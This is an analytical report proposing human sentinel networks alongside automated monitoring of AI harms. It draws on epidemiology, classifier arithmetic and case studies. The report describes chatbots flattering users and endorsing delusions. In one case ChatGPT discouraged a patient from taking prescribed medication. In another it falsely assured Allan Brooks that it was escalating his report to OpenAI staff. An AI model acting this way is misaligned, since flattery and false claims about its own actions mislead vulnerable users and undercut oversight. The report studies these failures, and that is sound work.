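# Human sentinel networks as a complement to automated monitoring of AI harms

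## Public health surveillance and its terms applied to AI harms

Public health surveillance is the ongoing collection and analysis of data on harm in a population in order to act on it. Health agencies use it to find outbreaks and to track injuries, poisonings and chronic illness. They rarely rely on one source. Laboratories send in results, software scans hospital data, selected clinics report every week, and members of the public submit reports. The selected clinics form a sentinel network, a standing group recruited to look for specified harms and report on a schedule, even when they see none. A human sentinel network for artificial intelligence (AI) would do the same for harms from AI systems. It would complement automated monitoring, in which software scans AI conversations, system logs or news for signs of harm.

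### One case and the people around it

Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event, slept about five hours over the next six nights, and had long, intense conversations with ChatGPT. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, the replies included "You're not crazy… you might be a prototype for what's next." The chatbot also discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that emergency doctors had prescribed, and he cited that advice when he at first refused it. Doctors detained him under mental health law, and he recovered. Shah and Morrin call the chatbot's contribution speculative and think the drugs were the more likely cause.

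Several parties could have noticed. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, had the conversation on its servers, and software that scans conversations might have flagged it while it was going on, but could not have checked what the man typed against his actual condition. The man noticed little beyond his insomnia. His partner and a friend noticed a week of strange behaviour and took him to hospital. The doctors recognised mania, and they learned of the chatbot because he and his partner told them. A journalist would probably have found out last, if someone had brought the story to one. That order can reverse for a new kind of harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) observes that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to identify harms from technology.

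Who is able to notice a harm varies from case to case. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl with mania whose parents confiscated her phone and found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months. The 29-year-old woman in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, so no clinic or relative could have reported them. Doctors can miss important details even when patients are fairly open. In some of the cases reviewed in *The Parallel Consultation*, patients disclosed using a chatbot but not what they had typed into it.

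Relatives and users also describe the same kind of event differently. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 accounts from users and 90 from people close to them. Loss of insight, where the person no longer recognises that they are ill, was 37.9 percentage points more common in the accounts from people close to users. This is roughly what we would expect if the illness itself stops people from reporting it, although relatives may also be reporting more severe cases.

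### The designs

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) standard guidance on evaluating surveillance, *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems* (German, Lee and colleagues, 2001), defines surveillance as ongoing, systematic and tied to public health action. The 185 accounts are useful evidence but don't meet that definition, because a support group, the Human Line Project, gathered them through a web form over six months, and nobody had a duty to act on them. Morrin and colleagues did the work partly because no surveillance data on these harms existed.

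Collection is passive when the agency waits for reports and active when it asks for them. Vermont once used both methods at the same time. Doctors could send unsolicited reports of notifiable diseases to the health department, and an employee telephoned a random sample of practices every week to ask for reports. Active collection costs money, though not always much. A Kentucky programme that solicited hepatitis A reports spent $4,299 on staff and telephone calls in 1983, or about $480 for each of the nine cases it found that the passive system would have missed. Treating those patients' contacts prevented an estimated seven more cases.

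The sampled Vermont practices amount to a small sentinel network, which is valuable partly because it records when practices see no cases. A practice that reports no measles by telephone gives information about a roughly known group of patients, whereas a doctor who never writes in may have seen no measles or may have lost the form. The AI equivalent might be a psychiatric emergency service that asks every new patient about chatbots and sends in a weekly count. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that clinicians ask such questions as part of a "technological history", but a sentinel network would also need them to report the results regularly.

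Syndromic surveillance looks for unusual patterns in early indicators, before anyone has confirmed a case or its cause. New York City's health department, for example, tracks the complaints that bring people to emergency departments each day, such as fever or diarrhoea, without waiting for laboratory results. But these indicators can also change for reasons unrelated to illness. Public health staff quoted in *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) would not accept a fully automatic system, because a jump in hospitalisations can come from an outbreak or from a new rule about how hospitals record admissions, and a person can often tell which.

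In participatory reporting, members of the public report on their own experience. Australia's FluTracking project sends volunteers a short weekly questionnaire about cough and fever, so it can detect illness in people who never see a doctor. This is active surveillance because the organisers ask for reports, whereas passive surveillance relies on people deciding to send them.

### How to judge a surveillance system

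German and colleagues set out nine attributes. The right-hand column below carries each over to AI harms.

| Attribute | Meaning | Applied to AI harms |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of real cases, or of real outbreaks, that the system detects | How many users with chatbot-reinforced delusions ever reach the data? |
| Positive predictive value | Share of reports or alerts that prove to be real | How many flagged conversations involve someone who is actually ill? |
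| Representativeness | Match between the reported cases and all cases, by time, place and person | 68.6% of the accounts in Morrin and colleagues came from North America |
| Timeliness | Speed between the steps from onset to action | Does the signal arrive while the same product is still on sale? |
| Acceptability | Willingness of people and organisations to take part | Will clinics still answer in the third year? |
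| Simplicity | Ease of structure and operation | Can a nurse apply the criteria without reading a transcript? |
| Flexibility | Ability to take on new needs at little extra cost | How much work is it to add a new product or type of fraud? |
| Data quality | Completeness and validity of what the system records | Do the forms for users and relatives cover the same facts? |
| Stability | Reliability, and availability when needed | What happens if a company withdraws its data? |

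Reports of previous psychiatric diagnoses illustrate the row on data quality. Such a diagnosis appears in 54.7% of the users' accounts and only 8.9% of the relatives', but the relatives' form had no question about diagnoses.

Sensitivity and positive predictive value both come from a two-by-two table:

| | Harm occurred | Harm did not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | A | B |
| Not reported | C | D |

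Sensitivity (of cases) = A / (A + C)

Positive predictive value = A / (A + B)

In a hypothetical city with 200 real cases in a year, a network files 80 reports, of which 50 prove real. Then A is 50, B is 30 and C is 150, which gives a sensitivity of 25% and a positive predictive value of 62.5%. If the network loosens its criteria for filing a report, and 300 come in, 90 of them real, sensitivity rises to 45% but positive predictive value falls to 30%. The staff then have 210 false reports to investigate instead of 30.

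An agency can calculate predictive value by following up the reports it receives. Sensitivity is harder to calculate because C consists of cases nobody reported, so the agency needs outside data such as medical records. It can also use capture-recapture, which uses the overlap between two separate lists of cases to estimate how many are on neither. German and colleagues point out that a system that misses most cases can still track a trend if the share it misses stays about the same. A burst of publicity changes that share, and chatbot harms get a lot of publicity.

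A network's sensitivity to outbreaks is separate from its sensitivity to individual cases. A network that receives reports of one case in fifty might still detect every large cluster, or it might receive reports of many scattered cases without its staff ever connecting them. The attributes of a surveillance system also do not necessarily improve together. In a controlled trial that the CDC guidelines cite, active surveillance found more cases than passive surveillance but did not find them sooner.

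### Case definitions, incidents and hazards

A case definition is the written set of criteria for deciding what counts as the harm, so every cell of the two-by-two table depends on it. For a disease, it can combine symptoms, laboratory results, behaviour, and facts about person, place and time. It often has grades such as confirmed, probable and possible. The definition is meant to make cases from different clinics comparable.

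"AI psychosis" has no agreed definition. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that the popular label implies an unproven causal claim, and they prefer "AI-associated psychosis", which records only that the two things occurred together. They add that authorities could track cases if clinicians agreed on criteria. The 185 accounts, which pairs of clinically experienced raters coded independently, show the effect of lacking such criteria. The raters agreed on whether delusions were present 70.8% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). Kappa was 1.00 for death by suicide and 0.27 for harm to others. Raters seem to judge much more reliably from brief public accounts whether someone died than whether a belief was delusional.

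A graded definition would help here. For example, a case might be classed as possible if a user or relative describes a fixed false belief that grew during heavy chatbot use, probable if a clinician has also diagnosed a delusion, and confirmed if someone has also seen a transcript in which the chatbot endorsed the delusion. The man in Shah and Morrin's report would then be a confirmed case. "Confirmed" would mean only that the delusion and the endorsement both happened, not that one caused or worsened the other.

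No single definition covers every AI harm. A partner or psychiatrist notices a delusion, a bank notices a voice-clone fraud, and a radiologist notices a misread scan. The denominators also differ, and may be users, telephone calls or scans. Adding these events together gives a total that can rise or fall without anyone knowing how to respond. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template that makes the choice of events and denominator explicit: among these subjects, with this opportunity for harm, how many of these events occur per period? Bommasani and colleagues would begin with a few tightly defined harms and revise the list regularly, because over-inclusive criteria have overwhelmed reporting systems in other fields. That approach seems right for counting harms but less good for noticing new ones, so a network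 should also have a category for events that fit none of its definitions.

The broadest definitions in use come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A chatbot that tells a patient to refuse medication has created a hazard even if the patient takes the pills anyway, and a network that counted only incidents would not record it.

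The OECD's monitor uses language models to apply these definitions to news stories. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) classifies coverage of a study of 54,000 Danish patients as an incident because the study gave evidence of realised harm. OECD's *Ethical Risks of AI Mental Health Chatbots for Children* (2025) puts a general article about risks in neither category because it described no particular event. These classifications are sensible for news, but the definitions do not allow for degrees of doubt about causation, and most of the doubt about chatbots and mental illness is about causation. The man who took psilocybin was certainly harmed, but his own doctors could not determine whether the chatbot led to the harm, even indirectly. "Possible incident" would describe his case better than either OECD term.

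### Where the comparison with disease holds, and where it weakens

Epidemiologists often don't know how many people a pathogen has reached, and they hear about only some of those who fall ill. AI harms present both problems, so Mengesha and colleagues, and Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, have adapted epidemiological methods to AI incident data. Exposure, the amount of use or contact that creates an opportunity for harm, is mostly known to companies, if to anyone. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Au Yeung and colleagues note that no outsider has validated the figure, and that it does not distinguish AI-associated delusions from psychosis of any other origin. People who never use a chatbot also have some exposure, which *The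 Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the ambient component. This exposure complicates any comparison of a population before and after AI became widespread.

The comparison holds even if AI harm is not contagious, because the CDC guidelines cover injuries and toxic exposures as well as infections. Their advice on lead poisoning applies fairly well to AI. They suggest that when harm develops slowly, quick data on exposure may be more useful than quick data on illness, since a child with high blood lead needs help before any symptoms appear. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026) similarly argues that much psychological harm from chatbots cannot be reduced to a single dangerous reply or conversation, and that existing monitoring concentrates on acute crises.

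The comparison is weakest for case confirmation. *From Knowledge to Legitimacy* (2026) lists laboratory-confirmed diagnosis among the main supports of traditional surveillance. Laboratories can also link cases. In Minnesota, genetic subtyping of *E. coli* samples revealed outbreaks that would otherwise have gone unrecognised, because it showed which patients had caught the same strain. No blood test shows that a chatbot caused a delusion. The emergency department ran routine blood tests on Shah and Morrin's patient, and the results were normal. A transcript with the product and model version attached is probably the nearest substitute for a strain type. It can link cases to a common source but cannot establish cause.

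AI products also change faster than most pathogens, and the changes reach all users at about the same time. In April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, had made it sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. It withdrew the update within days. ChatGPT gained memory across conversations that same month. Morrin and colleagues found that the harms with a known date of onset clustered in the second and third quarters of 2025, though they add that this may only reflect growing use. If a network reports monthly, a bad update could be released and withdrawn between reports. However, a release date marks the start of an exposure more precisely than the data epidemiologists usually have, and a company can withdraw a model, which is not possible with a pathogen such as influenza.

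Some AI harms are deliberate. One of Abraham and colleagues' case studies is deepfake fraud, in which criminals use AI to imitate a real person's face or voice. Unlike bacteria, which can evolve resistance to antibiotics but can't learn how they are monitored, fraudsters may change their methods once they learn which patterns trigger an alert. Someone with a grudge against a company could also flood an open reporting form with false reports. For deliberate harms, experience in computer security and fraud detection is likely to be a better guide than epidemiology.

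### What exists so far

As of December 2026, nobody appears to be running a full sentinel network for AI harms, but parts of one exist. The OECD monitor collects news automatically, and the OECD is developing an open submission process to accompany it. The crowdsourced AI Incident Database held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The Human Line Project collects accounts from users and families. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, says the coverage of such collections is very uneven because most people have never heard of them and so do not submit anything.

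The law requires little reporting of AI harms. Mengesha and colleagues found in May 2026 that only the European Union, California and, from 2027, New York required AI-specific incident reports, and that the two state laws cover just a handful of frontier developers and the most extreme events. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* lists the lack of independent, verifiable incident reporting for commercial chatbots among the obstacles to learning about their risks. Bommasani and colleagues propose mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, which would bring in more reports but would not create a standing group of observers.

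Medicine has come closest to a sentinel network for AI harms. In August 2026 ECRI, a US patient safety nonprofit, opened its Problem Reporting Network to errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI in patient care, as AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* describes. Nearly a third of the 124 quality and safety leaders in an ECRI survey had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading. But ECRI invites clinicians to report problems when they see them, and has not recruited particular hospitals to check every week and report even when they find nothing. A month with few reports could therefore mean that the software was safe or that clinicians were too busy to report.

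## What automated monitoring of AI harms detects and misses

Software can scan the same servers or news feeds every day, so a fall in its alerts is easier to interpret than a fall in voluntary reports, which may fall just because clinicians are busy. But software can only scan text that reaches it, and when a harm is rare, most of its alerts may be false. Both problems affect OpenAI's monitoring of ChatGPT conversations and the OECD's monitoring of the news.

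### From conversation to alert

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes how companies that run AI systems monitor them in layers. Classifiers, which are programs that estimate how likely a text is to belong to a category such as self-harm or fraud, score conversations as they happen. These classifiers have to be quick. Flagged conversations then go to slower classifiers that do more computation, and other software periodically searches stored logs for failures that the quick classifiers may miss. Staff discard false alerts and give the rest a severity level, which determines where they go next.

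How OpenAI monitors and responds to harm depends on the type of harm. It scans text, images and audio in real time, and uses outside tools and blocklists to look for child sexual abuse material. If a user seems to be planning to hurt someone else, OpenAI sends the conversation to a small team that knows its usage policies and can ban the account. If a user expresses suicidal intent, the main safeguard is that the chatbot has been trained to refer them to a crisis line. OpenAI can also alert a parent who has linked their account to a teenager's. It can count the flagged conversations and publish an estimate of how common they are.

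Reviewer capacity is probably the tightest bottleneck. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked documents that other people read users' prompts, including sensitive and personal ones, to improve OpenAI's models. These readers presumably add little to the company's capacity for safety review.

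### Why most alerts about a rare harm are false

Suppose a company scans one million conversations, and in 0.15% of them, or 1,500, the user is planning suicide. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% flags 1,350 of these and misses 150. If its specificity is 99%, it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 conversations, or 9,985. Both accuracy figures are invented for this example.

Positive predictive value = 1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) = 11.9%

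About seven in eight alerts are false, although the classifier correctly classifies 99% of harmless conversations. OpenAI likewise notes in a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations, much as an accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

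The company could require a higher score before raising an alert, or run a second check on everything the classifier flags. The table compares these options, again with invented figures.

| Method | True alerts | False alerts | Predictive value | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier (90% sensitivity, 99% specificity) | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% | 150 |
| Higher threshold (60% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity) | 900 | 999 | 47% | 600 |
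| Original classifier, then a second check (90% sensitivity, 95% specificity) | 1,215 | 499 | 71% | 285 |

The second check looks much better, but the calculation optimistically assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If one classifier mistakes a novelist's draft of a suicide note for a real one, another probably will too.

Even with a predictive value of 71%, reviewers would have many alerts to read. OpenAI claimed more than one billion weekly users in September 2026, according to *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, an arm of the US advocacy group Common Sense Media. If each user had one conversation a week, the two checks together would leave about 1.7 million weekly alerts. Reading them all would take about 1,700 reviewers, each reading 200 a day, five days a week. A tiny team could read only the top of a ranked list. Those alerts would include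 a higher share of real cases, but alerts about people who hint at suicide in mild or ambiguous words would tend to rank near the bottom and go unread.

### What OpenAI's prevalence figures measure

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, which would be 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it then had. It also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fall into more than one category, so adding the percentages would count them more than once.

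These figures are weekly, so nobody can work out an annual total from them. In a stable group of users, the share showing signs of psychosis over a year could range from 0.07%, if they were the same people every week, to about 3.6%, or 52 times as high, if they were different people each week. A health service would want to know whether it faces a small group with lasting illness or a much larger one with brief episodes.

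OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Its figure for users covers only explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, so dividing one figure by the other would not show how many such messages each person sends.

The company calls these its best current estimates, says that they may change materially, and warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on the result. The invented classifier shows how large. It flags 11,335 conversations in a million, or 1.1335%, when the true rate is 0.15%. An analyst who knows how accurate the classifier is can correct for this:

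True rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

True rate = (1.1335% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.15%

Now suppose the specificity is 98.9%, but the analyst still believes it is 99%. The classifier flags 1.23335% of conversations, and the formula gives a prevalence of 0.26%. An error of 0.1 percentage points in specificity has raised the estimate by three quarters. OpenAI gave neither the sensitivity nor the specificity of its system, so outsiders can't check how it calculated prevalence from flags. The figures are good evidence that such conversations number in the hundreds of thousands or more, but I would not read a change from 0.07% to 0.09% as a real increase.

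OpenAI also used its monitoring to evaluate a model update. It estimated a 65% reduction in the rate of responses that fell short of its standards in challenging mental health conversations. This estimate measures the chatbot's replies, and conversation logs don't show whether fewer users became ill.

### The Brooks transcripts

In May 2025 Allan Brooks spent weeks talking with ChatGPT, whose replies encouraged him to believe that he had discovered critical internet vulnerabilities and that the fate of the world was in his hands. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, later obtained the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, with Brooks's permission. Adler (2025) reports in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages when he ran them on the transcripts.

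The tools were classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and made public. According to Futurism, they classified more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness. OpenAI had not said whether it used these classifiers on live conversations. Adler argued, according to Fortune (2025), that the company should have been able to flag some of this behaviour as it happened.

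The analysis shows that existing software could recognise the pattern. It is weaker evidence that the same software would have made a good alarm, because Adler already knew how the conversation had ended. The classifiers would also have to be run on a large sample of ordinary conversations to see how often they flag those. Fortune cites Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thought the underlying model was far too inclined to agree, so many harmless chats might also have scored high. An alarm would probably work better if it required a high rate of agreement over several weeks of heavy use, since most people don't write to a chatbot that much.

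These classifiers also rate the chatbot's messages, not the user's condition. This is useful because a company can measure flattery more easily than delusion, and can retrain the model to flatter less. But flattery is an exposure that may contribute to delusion, and many people receive it without becoming delusional.

Brooks tried to report what had happened, first by asking ChatGPT, which falsely assured him that it was escalating the conversation within OpenAI and that staff would review it as a serious incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot trigger a human review and has no information about whether automatic flags exist. Brooks then wrote to the support team about severe psychological harm and offered full transcripts. Support replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him. When he objected, he got a generic message about the chatbot's errors, and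 a third attempt went no better. OpenAI had a detailed report from the person harmed and software that could have corroborated it, but apparently nobody used the software to check the report.

### Parental alerts tested with invented teenagers

Missed cases are hard to count from company logs. An outside tester can instead invent a case and check whether the system detects it. Common Sense Media's institute did this with ChatGPT for Teens, a set of settings and classifiers that OpenAI launched in August 2026 for accounts it believes belong to users aged 13 to 17.

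Youth AI Safety Institute testers opened more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. They posed as four teenagers: one who was suicidal, one who cut herself and two who had eating disorders. They disclosed these problems explicitly from the first few exchanges, in conversations that lasted between a few minutes and an hour. OpenAI aimed to send an alert within an hour, but the testers received none.

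OpenAI disputed the result, saying that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Accounts apparently must be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts, a condition OpenAI added to its help pages after reviewing the draft assessment. The institute rechecked its accounts and found that some had been linked for longer than three hours and some for less.

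The number in each group matters. If only six had been linked for long enough, for example, zero alerts would still be consistent with a system that detects nearly 40% of such conversations, since a system with a 39% detection rate would miss six in a row about one time in twenty. Even so, a 40% detection rate would be poor, because these disclosures were about as explicit as they get. A parent who links the accounts because of a crisis that evening would also not expect a three-hour wait.

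The testers did get alerts on two accounts that they used for weeks. Before the launch, they ran 990 prompts on one account, including 541 that child psychiatrists had judged serious enough to warrant a crisis resource. They received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. After the launch, they ran 450 prompts on the other account, 251 of them serious, and again received two alerts, this time within an hour of testing the relevant topics.

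A parent doesn't need an alert for every message, so two alerts for 541 prompts does not mean a sensitivity of 0.4%. If we count teenagers instead of prompts, the system detected both. The institute infers that alerts depend more on an account's accumulated history than on the severity of what a teenager writes. That might be right, but four alerts on two accounts are little evidence, and accounts in use for weeks may have triggered alerts because they had been linked for long enough. Either way, a teenager who makes a first disclosure soon after the accounts are linked could go unnoticed.

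The institute also checked whether ChatGPT referred teenagers to help. It ran 201 prompts that warranted a referral before and after the launch:

| Content of the response | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Names a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Gives any crisis, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encourages the teenager to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT also produced false positives, offering a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder that did not warrant one. OpenAI answered that its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18 users over the period, according to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026). Both findings could be true, because scripted prompts differ from the real mix of teenage conversations, and the number of hotlines displayed would also rise if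 more teenagers used ChatGPT or more of them were in distress. The institute acknowledges that changes in the underlying model could explain some of the difference between its two rounds of tests, and it did not calculate how well its raters agreed.

Safeguards for teenagers only help if the company knows which users are teenagers. Testers spent seven days writing about puberty, lockers and middle school on accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and sometimes stated outright that they were 13. None of the accounts switched to the teen version. According to Fried, OpenAI replied that its age prediction can take up to two weeks, so the test may have been too short. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, but this does not seem to have softened its rating of "unacceptable risk".

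### From news story to database entry

The OECD's monitor depends on journalists to notice the harm. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an event. OECD software retrieves the events tagged with AI concepts, about 1,000 a day, and handles them as follows:

1. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, filters out events whose summaries seem unrelated to AI incidents or hazards. A larger one, GPT-4o, then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
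2. The models classify the individual articles in the same way, and the most common label wins. If an event starts as an incident but the models label two of its three articles as hazards, it becomes a hazard.
3. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in details such as the country and the type and severity of harm. It works from three articles by different outlets, which the software picks by each outlet's ranking in its country.
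4. The software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether the event belongs with any of them.

The process runs daily on events that are one to four days old. This delay is short only when measured from the story's publication. If a family speaks to a reporter a year after a death, the delay from the death is a year and a few days.

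According to the OECD's description, the 1,000 events yield about 10 incidents or hazards a day, though elsewhere it gives an average of 30. Either way, the models reject about 97% or more of the events. If they were wrong about just 1% of those rejections, the monitor would miss about 10 real incidents or hazards a day, as many as it records if the lower figure is right. The published method includes no error rate, and the OECD does not independently verify the articles.

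How the software groups articles also affects the count. It adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. A death reported when it happens and again when the family sues could therefore appear twice, unless o3-mini detects the match. A researcher counting harms would have to check for such duplicates by hand and correct for journalists' uneven attention to different harms and countries.

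Language models can also rate incidents that people have already submitted. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses them on reports in the AI Incident Database, as MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* explains. The models rate each incident on 13 kinds of harm, including psychological harm and financial loss, at five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Their ratings match expert consensus about as closely as two independent experts' ratings match each other. This is less reassuring where experts disagree, and the raters of the 185 accounts agreed poorly on some harms. The ratings also depend on how much the original report contains. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so if a report on a fraud leaves out the victim's breakdown, the incident's psychological harm can be rated negligible.

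### Blind spots and advantages

Much of the harm happens offline. ChatGPT's logs do not record whether a man stopped taking his tablets or whether a teenager hurt herself after closing the app. If an account stops being used, its owner may have died, recovered or switched to a rival chatbot. Evidence is also often scattered across companies. A voice-cloning service might have a record of someone generating a short script, while the victim's bank has a record of the payment. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single organisation can observe every indicator of harm, and that detecting some diffuse harms depends entirely on reports from the people affected.

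Classifiers that score one message or conversation at a time have difficulty detecting slow harm. A person who gradually gives up their friends for a chatbot may never write anything alarming. OpenAI has tried to address part of this with safety summaries, which carry relevant context from earlier conversations into later ones. In OpenAI's tests across multiple conversations on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. These tests covered sensitive cases that OpenAI had already defined, so they provide little evidence about gradual isolation, and a summary doesn't help when the person moves to another company's product. MIT researchers acknowledge a similar gap in their tracker, which rates single incidents and therefore omits harms that build up over many events, such as job losses.

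Some conversations never reach a provider. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, and run it on a private computer. The developer then has no logs to scan, and the user can switch off any safety classifier included with the model. Criminals have a reason to do this, so monitoring by providers will probably understate fraud more than it understates accidental harm. A fraud victim can still tell a bank or the police about the voice they heard on the phone, though they may not know that software produced it.

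Automated monitoring also misses harms that nobody has thought to look for. In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a flood of emails from people having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes the emails as one of the first signs of trouble. OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times, which carried the same article. The people who wrote in raised the problem before the company did, although it had far more data.

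Software that does not need a list of harms in advance might narrow this gap. OpenAI has used AI judges to review millions of conversations in multiple languages for anything that seemed to go wrong for the user. The judges found problems that users had described outright, others that showed only in a subtle change of tone, and some that users apparently could not perceive and so could not have reported. This is an advance on fixed categories, but an AI judge still has only the text to work from and cannot consult people who know the user.

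Some evidence of how much conventional automated monitoring misses comes from production incidents, which are failures of a running service. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of these incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which humans reported 38.3% and automated monitors reported the rest. Engineers have long experience of monitoring for such failures, and the symptoms appear in the system's own data. Symptoms of harm to users' mental health often don't, so the share of those harms that only people notice is probably higher.

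Despite these gaps, automated monitoring has the advantage of scale. A clinic with 5,000 patients would expect three or four cases of something that affects 0.07% of them, too few to detect a trend, whereas a provider can track the rate across hundreds of millions of users. The provider can also quickly compare the days before and after a model update, but this helps only if it measures the right thing. OpenAI admitted that it did not catch the sycophancy of its April 2025 update before launch.

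Consistency is the other main benefit. A fixed classifier applies the same criteria to every conversation, while the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. But a fixed classifier also repeats its mistakes. If it fails to recognise the slang that one group of teenagers uses for self-harm, it will miss that group every week, and the trend line will still look stable. Companies also revise their classifiers, and OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with its past ones. To tell a real change in harm from a change in measurement, OpenAI would have to run the old and new versions on the same conversations for a while.

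## Choosing sentinel sites and calculating what they can detect

Members of a sentinel network join, drop out and miss weeks, so the network also has to distinguish real changes in harm from changes in measurement. ILINet, the US outpatient influenza network, already has a method for this, and an AI-harm network could copy much of it.

### How ILINet runs

State health departments recruit volunteer members from family practices, paediatric clinics, urgent care centres, university health services and similar places. *Optimizing Provider Recruitment for Influenza Surveillance Networks* (Scarpino, Dimitrov and Meyers, 2012) reports that members regularly drop out, so Texas recruits all year, mainly in its cities. About 4,000 providers across the country now report each week, according to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*, and in the 2024–25 season their reports covered more than 124 million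 visits.

Each practice counts the patients who have a fever of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough or sore throat. Following CDC's *ILINet Workfolder with Instructions on Reporting in ILINet* (2019), it then enters that count by age group on a website, along with the total number of patients it saw for any reason. The total is needed to judge a count of zero, because it shows how many patients, say 150, the practice saw without finding a case.

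Doctors can apply the case definition without deciding what caused the fever. Until 2021 it excluded patients whose illness had a known cause other than influenza, but the CDC dropped that condition, so the count now includes anyone with the symptoms. An AI network should probably do the same, because "new delusion in a patient who uses a chatbot daily" is much easier to apply than "delusion caused by a chatbot", and investigators can look into cause later. Doctors can still apply simple criteria inconsistently, and Scarpino and colleagues warn that they may apply the definition loosely in many ILINet reports.

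The CDC combines the states' percentages, weighted by population, and compares the result with a baseline. The baseline is the average percentage in weeks with little influenza over the previous three seasons, plus two standard deviations. For 2025–26 the national baseline is 3.1%, but regional baselines range from 2.0% around Nebraska to 4.5% in the region that includes New York. A figure of 3% would therefore be unusually high in Nebraska's region but not in New York's.

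For its maps of local activity, the CDC recalculates the baseline every week from the practices that reported. It uses each practice's own history, or the typical figure for that type of practice if the practice is new to the network. If a paediatric clinic that always sees a lot of feverish children misses a week, the expected percentage falls along with the observed one, so the missing report doesn't look like a decline in influenza. The CDC publishes the results in a weekly report, where practices can see what their counts contributed to.

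### Where to put the sites

The cheapest way to build a network is to accept whoever volunteers. Volunteers are usually keen, but they may cluster in places that already have plenty of observers. Scarpino and colleagues tested whether Texas could do better. They created one imaginary provider for each zip code, gave these providers the reporting habits and errors of real ones, and compared four ways of choosing among them:

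- *Random:* pick zip codes at random, with more populous ones more likely to come up. This imitates an open call for volunteers.
- *Density:* start with the most densely populated zip code and work down.
- *Coverage:* maximise the number of people who live within 20 miles of a provider. Polgreen and colleagues had developed this method for Iowa.
- *Information:* at each step, add the provider that most improves the network's estimate of influenza and pneumonia hospitalisations across the state, given the providers already chosen.

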